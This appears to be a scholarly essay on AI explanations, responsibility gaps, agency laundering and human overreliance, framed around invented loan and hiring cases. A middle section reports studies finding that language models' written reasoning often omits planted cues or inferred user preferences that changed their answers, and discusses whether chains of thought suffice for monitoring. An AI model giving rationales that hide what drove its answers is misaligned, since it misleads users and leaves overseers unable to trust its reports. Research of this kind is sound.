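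Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) draw a related contrast between AI agents and human subordinates in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. A manager can ask a subordinate whether he understands why something matters, and correct him if he does not. Such a conversation with an AI agent is not guaranteed to change how the agent later behaves.

Sparrow and Flenady go further and conclude that a machine's output, taken by itself, gives us no reason to believe or do anything. This sounds too strong, since a smoke alarm gives people a reason to leave a building. They could reply that somebody made and tested the alarm. But someone who finds an old thermometer in a shed can trust its readings after checking it in boiling water, even if she knows nothing about the manufacturer. She then vouches for the readings herself. Similarly, an officer who trusts the model because of its track record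 has to defend the inference from that record to this applicant.

*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* presents a rival view, arguing that treating a chatbot as a proxy for other agents cannot explain who owes what to the person it is talking to, and that responsibility seems to belong to the chatbot itself. It follows that either chatbots do not really speak, or we need a broader notion of responsibility. Neither option helps the refused applicant much. A broader notion might let him call the model responsible, but the model could still give him only more text.

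People do vouch for some claims about the model. The vendor told the bank that the model predicts default well, and the bank told the officer to use it. If the applicant questions the model's general accuracy, the officer can refer him to the bank, which can refer the question to the vendor. But the vendor's claim was about borrowers in general. Nobody at the vendor asserted that this applicant was likely to default, so the officer and her employer are left to answer questions about that.

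An explanation makes it even harder for the officer to pass the buck. McMyler distinguishes telling someone that something is true from arguing for it, because a person who argues gives reasons and leaves the listener to reach a conclusion. A bare "Refuse" on the officer's screen resembles telling, while "Refuse, because of the length of the loan, the amount and the small savings" is closer to arguing, since she can weigh those reasons herself. On McMyler's account, the reasons would therefore leave her with less right to pass the buck, even if they came from a human analyst.

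She can judge whether a long loan is risky, but she cannot see whether the length of the loan actually raised the score. She still has to trust the people who built and tested the explanation method on that point, and they are the ones who should defend it.

### Whether responsibility is a fixed quantity

Two people who do wrong and cause a harm can each be fully responsible for it, and neither can offer the other's involvement as an excuse. Michael Zimmerman, whose strict view of culpable ignorance would excuse many people we ordinarily blame, defended this position in *Sharing Responsibility* (1985), where he wrote that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie". His position conflicts with talk of shifting responsibility, which suggests that whatever one person loses, another must gain.

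In the usual illustration, two assassins' bullets hit a victim at the same moment, and either wound alone would have been fatal. Without the second assassin, the first would have had the same intention, fired the same shot and killed the same person. It is hard to see why the second assassin's presence should make the first any less responsible.

Suppose we could score the blame for the refused loan from 0 to 100. The officer noticed an odd savings figure and let it pass, so she deserves 60. We then learn that the bank skipped a test that would have caught such errors, so it deserves 70. On Zimmerman's view, the scores can add up to 130, and the officer's 60 does not fall to 30 because the bank deserves 70.

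Liability for compensation can be a fixed sum even if blame is not. If the refusal cost the applicant 1,000 euros, the payments should total 1,000, and every euro the bank pays is one the officer doesn't have to pay. This may be one reason people find it natural to talk of blame as something they can hand over.

Other people's conduct can still affect how much blame the officer deserves. If the bank had falsely assured her that a colleague checked every savings figure, she would have had less reason to worry about the odd figure. Her blame might fall from 60 to 20 because she was in a worse position to know about the error. An explanation could reduce her blame only in a similar way, by changing what she could know or do. In either case, her blame could fall without the model, the bank or the vendor becoming any more blameworthy.

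In the loan case, unlike that of the two assassins, the model's score and the officer were each only part of what caused the harm. The score did not refuse the loan by itself, and the officer might not have refused it without the score. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, considers Sara Bernstein's proposal that a person's responsibility is proportionate to their causal contribution. Whether partial causes are then less responsible depends on what causation is. If it is a transfer of energy, someone whose act was insufficient by itself contributed less. If it is making a difference, they contributed more than either assassin, since the harm would not have happened without them. On that second theory, a model's advice does not reduce the responsibility of an officer who could have stopped the refusal.

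Kiener is mainly concerned with answerability, which he treats as all or nothing. His rule made Herbert answerable to April without being to blame, because Herbert had helped to cause a harm he was obliged to prevent. Kiener's central example, from Bernard Williams, is a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver would be callous to treat the death as nothing to do with him, and the parents may demand that he answer for it.

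To explain why, Kiener builds on John Gardner's idea that a reason does not disappear when we fail to act on it. A parent who had good reason to take the children to the beach today but did not do so now has reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. Similarly, a driver who could not avoid hitting the child can still do the next best thing, which includes explaining what happened and assuring the parents that he took care.

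A complicated AI system has many people in something like the driver's position. In the loan case they would include the engineers, the people who tested the model, the managers who chose the 25 per cent guideline and the officer. Kiener concludes that we face an abundance of responsibility and not a gap. It is not feasible to hold everyone to account, but picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. He suggests that some of them could volunteer to be held to account, which would avoid singling them out unfairly.

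An answer of this kind need not say how the model works. Kiener thinks "I did my best, but I failed" can sometimes be enough. But the officer would not meet her duty to the applicant by reading out the model's three reasons, because he is entitled to hear about her part in the decision.

Many philosophers will reply that being answerable without fault is not really moral responsibility, or that a gap in blame remains. Oimann and Tollon (2024) observe that people in this debate often talk past each other because they do not fully state what they assume responsibility is. Kiener answers that a missing kind of responsibility is a gap only if we need it. In Kiener's view, once people reliably answer to one another, it is unclear why we would also need blame, except where the answers reveal that someone was at fault. This is a lot to ask of the people who were harmed. An applicant might hear from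 six people who all did their best, and still think something was missing.

### How an explanation could mislead people about responsibility

Adding a model to a decision may change whom others blame without changing who deserves blame. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, argue that post-hoc explanations could direct blame away from a system's developers and towards the system and the people it judges. Only some steps of their argument rest on data.

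| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| People blame AI systems that cause harm, whether or not the systems explain themselves. | Experiments on moral dilemmas, medicine, vehicles and bail |
| To blame someone is to respond to the reasons they acted on. | A philosophical theory of blame by T. M. Scanlon |
| A system that states reasons will seem to have acted on them. | Argument, helped by evidence that people treat robots as having intentions |
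| Such a system may attract more blame than an unexplained one. | Inference from research on how people assign blame |
| The people it judges will seem to have control over the outcome. | Argument from what designers say explanations are for |
| That control is often illusory. | Studies in which people misused explanations, and examples |
| Developers can exploit both false impressions. | Argument about their incentives and their power to choose what to explain |

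The prediction that explained systems attract more blame is open to doubt, because the research that Lima and colleagues cite also finds that people blame an agent less if it had justifiable reasons. A model that rejects an applicant for having small savings might therefore seem less blameworthy than one that gives no reason, and only a bad reason would clearly increase the blame.

Onlookers who blame a system more may still blame its developers just as much, unless they treat blame as a fixed total. Philosophers may be right that blame is not fixed in this way while most people assume that it is, so experiments are needed to test whether blaming the system reduces blame for its developers.

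Counterfactual explanations are the clearest example of the step about the people a system judges. Lima and colleagues argue that an explanation can give people the impression of control without giving them any. For example, telling a loan applicant that he lacks collateral doesn't help him if he can't get any.

The letter suggesting a term of 18 months instead of 48 has the same weakness. Ignoring interest, repaying 5,000 euros costs about 104 euros a month over 48 months and about 278 over 18. An applicant who chose the longer term because he could afford only 104 cannot use the suggestion. But anyone else who reads the letter may think the bank offered him a way to get the loan and he did not take it.

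Lima and colleagues see a similar risk in discrimination cases. In US employment law, victims of disparate treatment bear the burden of proof. Explanations that seem to help them prove discrimination could leave them to police a system they neither control nor understand.

Lima and colleagues say little about people in the officer's position. They note only that those who use such systems have power over the people they judge, depend on the designers, and may absorb some of the designers' responsibility because they are closer to the harm. They do not claim that designers are always solely responsible. Their recommendations are mainly for developers, who should ask at the outset whether a system needs explanations, prefer models that people can interpret directly, and avoid explanations that present the algorithm as an agent. A refusal letter could follow the last recommendation by stating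 that the bank does not lend when it estimates the risk of default at more than 25 per cent, which makes clear that the bank chose the limit. Lima and colleagues also want binding regulation, because they think companies left to regulate themselves could adopt explanations as a superficial ethical measure.

### Agency laundering

The idea that developers could exploit these impressions draws on an account of how people use technology to avoid having to explain themselves. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, introduce this account with an example that involves no technology. The chair of a university department wants to abolish a subject and has the authority to do it, but would rather avoid the anger of the colleagues who teach it. So the chair gives the decision to a committee of people who already want the subject gone. When the colleagues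 protest, the chair replies that the committee made the decision.

Rubel and colleagues hold that an agent, which can be a person or an organisation, launders its agency if it meets five conditions:

1. It is morally responsible for some area of decisions.
2. It ensures that another person, process or thing plays a causal part in that area.
3. It presents that other party as having morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability.
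4. By doing so, it obscures how far its own actions caused the results.
5. It therefore fails to give a proper account of events for which it is responsible.

The fifth condition separates the scheming chair from an honest one. Suppose another chair also expects a committee to abolish the subject, but appoints it out of a sincere belief in democratic decisions. Colleagues can fairly ask this chair why a committee is deciding, and they will get a true answer. The scheming chair owes them an account of the plan to abolish the subject, but the committee keeps them from knowing they should ask for one.

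Their example from the Houston school district shows how an explanation can have the same effect. To help decide which teachers to dismiss, the district used EVAAS, a program that estimates teachers' performance from their students' test scores. It defended the program as a reliable measure of students' progress. But progress is a poor guide to how well someone teaches, since most studies find that teachers have only a marginal effect on the scores. The scores therefore did not establish that the dismissed teachers were ineffective, which was the reason the district gave them. Rubel and colleagues conclude that the district misdirected the teachers, which is worse than giving them no reason.

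Uber's app reminds drivers when they are close to an earnings goal. Rubel and colleagues do not count this as laundering, because the company is open about what it is doing. The app also predicts periods of high fares, which attracts so many drivers that the high fares may disappear. Uber's former chief executive said of these fares, "The market is setting the price." Rubel and colleagues do count this as laundering, because Uber designed the fares and the prompts and owed its drivers an account of both.

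The bank could launder its agency with an explanation that is entirely true of the model. Suppose its managers decide to stop making small, long loans because they earn too little. They choose a model and a limit that they know will exclude nearly all such loans, and the bank writes to tell applicants that the length of the loan made the risk too high. The explanation is faithful, since the model did respond to the length of the loan, but it hides the managers' commercial decision, which applicants would need to know about if they wanted to object.

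Rubel and colleagues point out that an organisation can use a person, as well as software, to obscure its own involvement. It may put a human in the loop who has too little time or training to decide well. They add that a manufacturer could launder its agency by appealing to a responsibility gap. For example, if a toy robot injures a child and the company replies that nobody could have predicted what a learning machine would do, the company diverts attention from its decision to sell the toy without enough testing.

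A decision-maker who gives her own reasons avoids much of this. Rubel and colleagues approve of a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that lets judges consider a defendant's computer-generated risk score only if independent factors support the sentence. But they acknowledge that a judge might unknowingly make up independent reasons to fit the score, which would hide the software's influence. An officer who reads the model's justification before typing her own could make the same mistake.

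An agent can engage in laundering only if it is already responsible, so the five conditions cannot settle who was responsible in a disputed case. They describe the further wrong of preventing people from demanding an account. Rubel and colleagues leave open how far laundering has to be intentional, though under their definition it seems a well-meaning bank could do it by accident.

### Choices that people might do better to hand over

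Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that a loss of human responsibility is sometimes worth having, whereas the arguments so far have treated it as a harm or a pretence. He uses "tragic choice" to mean a conflict between moral obligations or values that no decision can fully resolve, so whoever decides has to sacrifice one of them. One of his examples is a doctor who has the time and resources to save only one of two patients, one aged 80 and the other 50.

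Danaher describes three ways of coping with tragic choices. People can convince themselves that the choice was not tragic, which he calls illusionism. They can delegate it to somebody else, or they can make it themselves and bear the psychological consequences, which he calls responsibilisation. Each has drawbacks. For instance, a colleague who takes over the doctor's choice has to live with it in her place, while a machine does not. Danaher concludes that autonomous machines can reduce the drawbacks of delegation, but only if we accept that sometimes nobody will be responsible for the result.

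He does not think that such gaps are always good or that delegating to machines is always virtuous, and he accepts that some systems make tragic choices harder to bear. He is concerned more with moral responsibility than with legal liability, according to a review in Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars recommend new work. A hospital could in principle pay compensation even if no doctor there had to carry the burden of the choice.

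Some philosophers deny that tragic choices exist. They argue that people can only have a duty to do what is possible, so the doctor never had a duty to save both patients. Others think that comparing the consequences, such as the years of healthy life each patient would gain, shows which duty was stronger. Danaher replies that these arguments seem unconvincing when we face such choices ourselves. If he gives money to a deworming charity because it does more good, he still thinks about the homeless people he could have helped instead. This is good evidence that the burden is real, which may be all he needs, but weaker evidence that the doctor has failed in a duty to the patient she could not save.

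Another objection is that the responsibility gap Danaher welcomes may not exist. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) argues that autonomous AI does not create one, and on Kiener's account the people who built and adopted a triage program would have to answer for its results. Somebody also has to decide how much weight the program should give a patient's age. That person makes the tragic choice once, for everyone, instead of at the bedside. Danaher could reply that the choice is easier to bear when it is made in advance and about nobody in particular. But then using the machine only moves the choice earlier, and someone is still responsible for it.

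Danaher values relieving people of the burden of making high-stakes decisions. Susienka agrees that it is a burden but objects to the relief. She thinks that someone who is refused insurance cover for life-saving treatment, or sentenced to life in prison, deserves a decision from somebody who appreciates what is at stake for them. She therefore defends a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and wants the public to debate which ones. She and Danaher disagree about whether the person affected has a claim that somebody should bear the burden. If a patient has that claim, relieving the doctor of the burden denies the patient something they are owed.

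Most decisions about loans and jobs fall outside Danaher's argument. When the loan officer wrongly refuses a good borrower, the cause is usually a mistaken prediction, and correcting it would not require her to sacrifice anyone else. His argument fits better when an official has one vacant flat and two families who both need it.

Even there, an explanation could spoil the benefit. Suppose a triage program selects the 50-year-old, with the explanation that he has more years of healthy life to gain. The staff may conclude that there was a correct answer, and that the older patient had no claim on them once the program had found it. Delegating the choice would then have left them with the illusion that it was never tragic. The doctor who speaks to the older patient's family would have a clear reason to give them, but might not think to acknowledge that the hospital had owed the older patient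 something too.

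## Tests of whether explanations are true of the model

How far Herbert can be excused for trusting a false reason depends partly on how common false reasons are. A false reason can fit everything in the file, so researchers have to compare explanations with the model's behaviour, usually by changing the input and watching the output.

### Lists of factors

The loan officer's screen lists the length of the loan as the largest factor. To test this, someone can shorten the loan from 48 months to 18, leave everything else unchanged and run the model again. If the risk falls sharply, length did matter, though the list's figure of 30 points may still be wrong. If the risk stays near 70 per cent, the list may be wrong, or the test may be misleading because a long loan and small savings are each enough for a high score, so changing only one has no effect.

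Another check is to run two explanation methods on the same case. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six post-hoc methods across eight models and four datasets and found that they often disagreed about the same prediction. Of the practitioners interviewed, 84 per cent had encountered such disagreements in their daily work, and they seemed to have no principled way to resolve them.

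*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) traces the disagreement to the methods' design. Eight popular methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, approximate the model's behaviour around a case, but differ in which nearby cases they consider and how they measure error. Suppose a model adds 20 points to the risk of any loan over 36 months and otherwise ignores length. For a 48-month loan, a method that compares it with loans of 47 and 49 months would show that length makes no difference, while one that compares it with a typical loan of 24 months would show that length added 20 points. Both results are correct for the loans compared, but the officer would draw opposite conclusions from them.

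Explanation methods can agree and still be wrong, since they can share a mistake. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. The officer would then see fewer contradictory lists of factors, but those lists could still be inaccurate. If she sees only one list, she won't know that another method would have ranked the factors differently.

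### Planting a cue

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among the papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did so. But something else in the prompt may have shaped both the reasoning and the answer, even though the reasoning comes first and so naturally seems to lead to the answer.

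*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2023 test in which Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts with features that favoured a particular answer, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert. The answers shifted towards the suggestion, but the written reasoning did not mention it. The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* interprets this result as ruling out a simple picture in which a question affects the answer only through the written reasoning.

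Later studies mostly follow the same steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a different answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the answer the cue suggests.
4. Count how many of those rationales acknowledge the cue.

In an invented example, a researcher asks 1,000 questions and the cue changes 100 answers. If 30 of those 100 rationales mention the cue, the rate of mention is 30 per cent. The other 70 leave out something that changed the answer. They make up 7 per cent of all 1,000 cases, so the result does not show that 70 per cent of all the model's rationales are false.

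Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* used this design with multiple-choice exam questions and six kinds of cue. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the cue in 25 per cent of the cases where the cue had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the cue tended to be longer, so length does not show that an explanation is faithful.

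Young then tested 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions. The cues changed 10,276 answers. Overall, the models acknowledged the cue 69.7 per cent of the time, with rates ranging from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of this variation, but the rate depended heavily on the kind of cue. It was 79.4 per cent for a supposedly stolen answer key, 53.9 per cent for a Stanford professor's opinion and 35.5 per cent for a claim that the model had already given the suggested answer in an earlier conversation. A bank might create a cue like this last one by showing a model its own previous recommendation.

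DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's study, almost double Anthropic's figure. Young suggests that his cues were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his standard for acknowledgement was broader. A second method of classifying the same responses, which began with a keyword search, gave 94.8 per cent. Because the percentages depend so much on the method, they are better for comparing models within a study than for estimating how often a rationale will mislead someone at work.

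People who use a model at work may also see less of its reasoning than researchers do. Young searched separately for words related to the cue in the models' reasoning and in their final answers. On average, about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning contained such words, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Keyword searches are crude, but the size of the gap suggests that an officer who receives only the finished rationale may often see no mention of the cue.

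Anthropic reported in its documentation for several later Claude models that tests of this kind no longer worked well, because the models had largely stopped following the cues. In *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, repeated the test on thirty models and found that all still followed some cues. The GPT-5.6 models often followed wrong cues and rarely mentioned them. Every model acknowledged wrong cues more often than correct ones, which is mildly reassuring because wrong cues do more harm. The scores again depended heavily on which model judged the transcripts. Several newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, also show only a summary of their reasoning, so some omissions may come from the summary.

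Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested whether 15 models adapted their answers to a user's preferences, such as political views. This is closer to office work than exam questions with planted answers are. Cues that stated or implied the preference appeared either in the user's message or in material that a software tool returned, such as emails or browsing history.

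All 15 models were less likely to record the decision to adapt when the cue came through a tool or when they had to infer it. As a share of all cases with a cue, unrecorded adaptation was 3 to 21 percentage points more common with tools. Telling the models to name their sources narrowed this gap in seven of them and widened it in four.

An assistant that can search Herbert's email could learn that he prefers graduates of certain universities and rank the applicants to suit him. Its rationale might cite the applicants' experience and leave out his preference. Herbert would then probably treat the ranking as independent support for his own judgement, even though it partly repeated that judgement.

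### Changing one fact about an applicant

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for influences on models' decisions that nobody had planted. They gave seven models pairs of loan, job or university applications that were meant to differ in a single fact. A language model suggested which facts to vary and wrote the variations. A fact counted as an unmentioned bias if varying it moved decisions in one direction by more than chance would explain, and if no more than 30 per cent of the responses cited it in pairs where the decision changed.

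In one pair of loan applications, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, describing the debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem, and approved the other, saying that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Neither response gave religion as a reason. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When changing the religion reversed a decision, only 12.4 per cent of the responses cited it.

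Two of Google's Gemma 3 models also favoured loan applicants who seemed proficient in English or wrote formally, by 3 to 5 points. Any unmentioned gender or race biases in the models favoured women and minority applicants. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift and leave open whether a particular one is unfair. They also warn that a variation may change more than the intended fact, although their quality check removed 42 per cent of the candidate factors.

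Their method counts a factor as mentioned even when the rationale dismisses it. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic details far more than the other models, but in loan cases it described them as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If such a detail did affect the decision, this rationale would mislead a loan officer more than one that omitted the detail, because she would think it had been considered and set aside.

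### Evidence that rationales are informative

An explanation can omit one influence and still reveal a lot about the model. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that a true explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. If a model gives different diagnoses to two heart patients who differ only in age, a good explanation of the first diagnosis should have mentioned age.

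They asked other language models to make these predictions, first without the explanation and then with it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the predictions are right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it. The explanation cuts the error rate from 30 per cent to 21 per cent, which removes 30 per cent of the errors and so counts as a gain of 30 per cent. For the 18 models they studied, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the gain ranged from 11 to 37 per cent.

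Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible explanation of the answer would have helped the predictors as much. They replaced some explanations with ones written by a different model that had given the same answer. The replacements helped less, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points depending on the model family. The advantage of a model's own explanations is small but consistent, which suggests that they contain some information an outsider could not work out from the answer.

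Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations, however, led all five predictors to the wrong conclusion. In one dilemma, a vehicle would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve, although anyone who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue. The explanations helped least with moral dilemmas, where the average gain was 6 per cent, and most with predicting diabetes, where it was about 43 per cent.

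Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that leaving out a cue does not by itself make a rationale unfaithful. A short text cannot report everything a large network computes, so the rationale may only be incomplete. One of their tests replaces the rationale with three dots. If the answer changes, the rationale was helping to produce it. In some models, more than half of the rationales judged unfaithful for omitting a cue passed another test of faithfulness.

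Zaman and Srivastava also generated many chains for each question. The chance that at least one of 16 chains from a small Gemma model would mention the professor's cue came close to 90 per cent. Much of this could be due to the number of attempts. If each chain independently had a 10 per cent chance of mentioning the cue, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would already be 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81 per cent. They reply that more than luck must be involved, because extra attempts barely helped the smaller models with other kinds of cue. But an officer usually reads only one rationale, so a mention in one of the other fifteen doesn't help her.

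*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that the same prompt can produce different answers and different explanations, so a single run is weak evidence about whether an explanation is true of the model. It adds that asking for an explanation can make a model's predictions worse, so a bank that requires explanations might also be changing the decisions it makes.

The more important difficulty is that reasoning can help cause an answer and still hide what a reader needs to know. Zaman and Srivastava found that chains written under a cue's influence often made the suggested answer more likely even after they had removed the cue from the question. Likewise, a prediction that April will soon leave could help cause her rejection, even though the model made that prediction because of her postcode. The rationale would pass the test with the three dots, but Herbert would not learn that the postcode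 had played a part.

An incomplete rationale can still be useful. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from a group that evaluates AI systems, examines whether chains of thought contain enough information for developers to monitor a model in practice, and its experiments suggest that they might. A loan officer's needs are simpler. If a rationale relies on savings of 900 euros, she can check that figure against the bank statements and find a typing error, even if the rationale leaves out other factors. She can also reject an obviously bad reason.

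### What the decision-maker could have noticed

These tests measure how often an explanation leaves out a cause. The officer's blame depends on whether she could have noticed the omission, and a low rate of acknowledgement doesn't show whether she could. In the example of the two religions, a person who read either response alone would have found a coherent argument about a real debt ratio. The problem was visible only when the two responses were compared, which an officer with one application can't do.

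Other omissions are easier to spot. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not detect when a rationale cites a known proxy in place of the factor itself. The method could therefore classify a rationale that cited April's university and postcode as omitting race, although Herbert might well see the connection. Similarly, an assistant's rationale might not mention an email that shaped its advice, but Herbert might have that email open on his other screen.

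The published rates change what people can reasonably believe about rationales in general. A bank that knows these rates has less excuse for telling its officers that the rationale on the screen shows why the model made its decision. An officer who has heard only the bank's assurance can more reasonably say she did not know, at least until she sees a reason that does not match the file.

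## Experiments on how explanations change what people do

An officer must open the file to notice that a reason does not match it. An explanation might make her more likely to open it, by pointing to a figure she ought to check. It might also make her less likely to, because a sensible reason seems to settle the matter and gives her something to tell the applicant. The explanation serves as a licence to act if it leads her to treat the refusal as justified without checking further.

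Researchers use the term overreliance for accepting a model's output when it is wrong. Automation bias is the broader tendency to defer to automated advice, whether or not it comes with a reason. A licence is only one possible cause of overreliance. The officer might also be tired, trust computers in general, or not know the right answer.

Being reassured by an explanation is sometimes reasonable. In *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship*, Giorgetti, Contissa and Basile (2025) argue that if doctors could check which scientific studies an output relied on, they could be confident that they were meeting the standards of evidence-based medicine and so were unlikely to face liability. This might reduce defensive medicine, the tests and treatments that doctors order mainly to protect themselves. The argument assumes that the doctor has looked at the studies, whereas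 the worry about licence concerns a doctor who feels the same confidence just from seeing them listed.

### How researchers measure overreliance

In the standard experiment, researchers choose cases with known answers. Some participants decide alone, some see a model's advice, and some see the advice with an explanation. The researchers make some of the advice wrong and count how often participants accept the wrong advice. Comparing the last two groups shows the effect of adding the explanation.

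Explanations can improve people's overall accuracy while making overreliance worse. In an invented example, a model gives the right answer in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. Explanations raise people's acceptance of right advice from 85 to 95 per cent, and of wrong advice from 50 to 70 per cent. Their overall accuracy rises from 78 to 82 per cent.

| Out of 100 cases | Advice only | Advice with explanation |
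|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 68 | 76 |
| Right advice rejected | 12 | 4 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 10 | 14 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 10 | 6 |
| **Correct decisions** | **78** | **82** |

A bank would probably be pleased with these results, because with explanations its officers make 82 correct decisions instead of 78, which is also better than the model's own 80. But the officers are there partly to catch the model's mistakes, and they now catch 6 of the 20 instead of 10. Without explanations, 10 of their 22 wrong decisions came from approving a wrong output. With explanations, 14 of 18 do, and in each of those 14 the officer can cite the model's explanation as a reason for the decision.

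### Explanations that persuade people

If a model is much better than the people it advises, anything that makes them agree with it will improve their results. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that this could account for many earlier successes. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with a model's help, but the model alone was right 87 per cent of the time.

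They therefore picked cases on which the model was about as accurate as people. The 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The comparison group saw the model's answer and confidence level. Other participants also saw an explanation, which was either a review with influential words or phrases highlighted or a short argument for the answer to a logic question.

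Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks. For beer reviews, people were right 89 per cent of the time with the confidence score alone and 88 per cent with the model's explanation of its answer. But for both beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

The exception was book reviews, where people resisted the model's mistakes slightly better with explanations. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the model less because most of these mistakes were obvious to a human reader. They could learn this because they found out after every answer whether they had been right, which a loan officer rarely does.

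In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 participants read data about university students and predicted who would drop out, so that struggling students could get extra help. After answering, they saw the advice of a model that was right in 11 of 15 cases, and could change their answer.

When the model disagreed with them, people switched 43 per cent of the time. The odds of switching were 6.5 times as high with a written explanation as with none, and 4.9 times as high with a bar chart. Highlighting the same kind of information in the data table had no clear effect. The estimates are rough, since the plausible range for written explanations is about 2 to 22. The written and bar-chart versions were also tested in a later round of the study with a different model, which may explain some of the difference.

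Overall, people switched to the model's advice more often when it was right (48 per cent) than when it was wrong (34 per cent). Those with no previous experience of AI who read written explanations switched almost as often to wrong advice (73 per cent) as to right advice (77 per cent). People with experience of AI did better, switching 51 per cent of the time to right advice and 37 per cent to wrong advice.

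False explanations can also do harm after people stop using the model. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Spitzer and colleagues asked people to identify architectural styles with an AI system's help. Incorrect written explanations made people less accurate both while they had the help and afterwards, when they worked alone. If the same happens in offices, Herbert could keep rejecting strong candidates because he thinks they are likely to leave, even after his company has switched the system off.

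In a similar experiment with pictures of birds, incorrect explanations harmed non-experts most. The explanations contradicted the pictures, so people who knew birds had a chance of noticing the errors. People have no such clue when an explanation fits the file but is false about the model.

### Explanations that expose mistakes

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking explained advice against the benefit of being right, so they don't inevitably defer to it. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task, so people had little reason to check.

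Five studies tested this with 731 people, using mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one. It was right 80 per cent of the time. The explanation was a coloured line showing the AI's route. When the AI was wrong, the line passed through a wall.

In easy and medium mazes, the coloured line made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In the hardest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they had the line. Solving a maze that size alone takes a long time, but checking whether a line crosses a wall is fairly quick. When the researchers replaced the line with written directions ("left, up, right, up"), the benefit disappeared. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct answer.

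In one version, the line changed colour after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw that version, but the result makes sense, since hardly anyone would choose an exit after seeing that a wall blocks the route to it.

A maze is unusual because the AI's explanation also proves that its answer is right. A route with no walls in the way leads to the exit, however the AI found it. The claim that "applicants with this profile tend to leave within a year" proves nothing about April, and Herbert has no quick way to test it. The loan officer can check a savings figure, but confirming it does not settle whether small savings justify a refusal.

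This helps explain why studies with language models disagree. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports three experiments on two kinds of problem. On abstract visual puzzles, people were no more accurate with a language model's explanation than with its answer alone. On LSAT logic problems, the model's explanations led to the highest accuracy and the best recovery from the model's errors, outperforming explanations by human experts. A reader can follow a written argument about a written problem step by step, but has to translate a written description of a visual pattern back into shapes, as with the written maze directions.

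The LSAT result still conflicts with that of Bansal and colleagues, who found no benefit from explanations on the same kind of question. One possible reason is that their explanations were as polished for wrong answers as for right ones. They took the explanations of correct answers from a preparation book, then wrote a supporting argument for every wrong option in the same tone and at similar length. A language model that makes a mistake may instead leave a visible gap in its argument, although fluent models may leave fewer such gaps as they improve.

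### Doctors and nurses

Results from experiments with online workers might not apply to professionals who know their subject. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published the largest clinical test covered here. In it, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants used written cases to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. The explanations were heat maps that coloured the parts of a chest X-ray the model had relied on.

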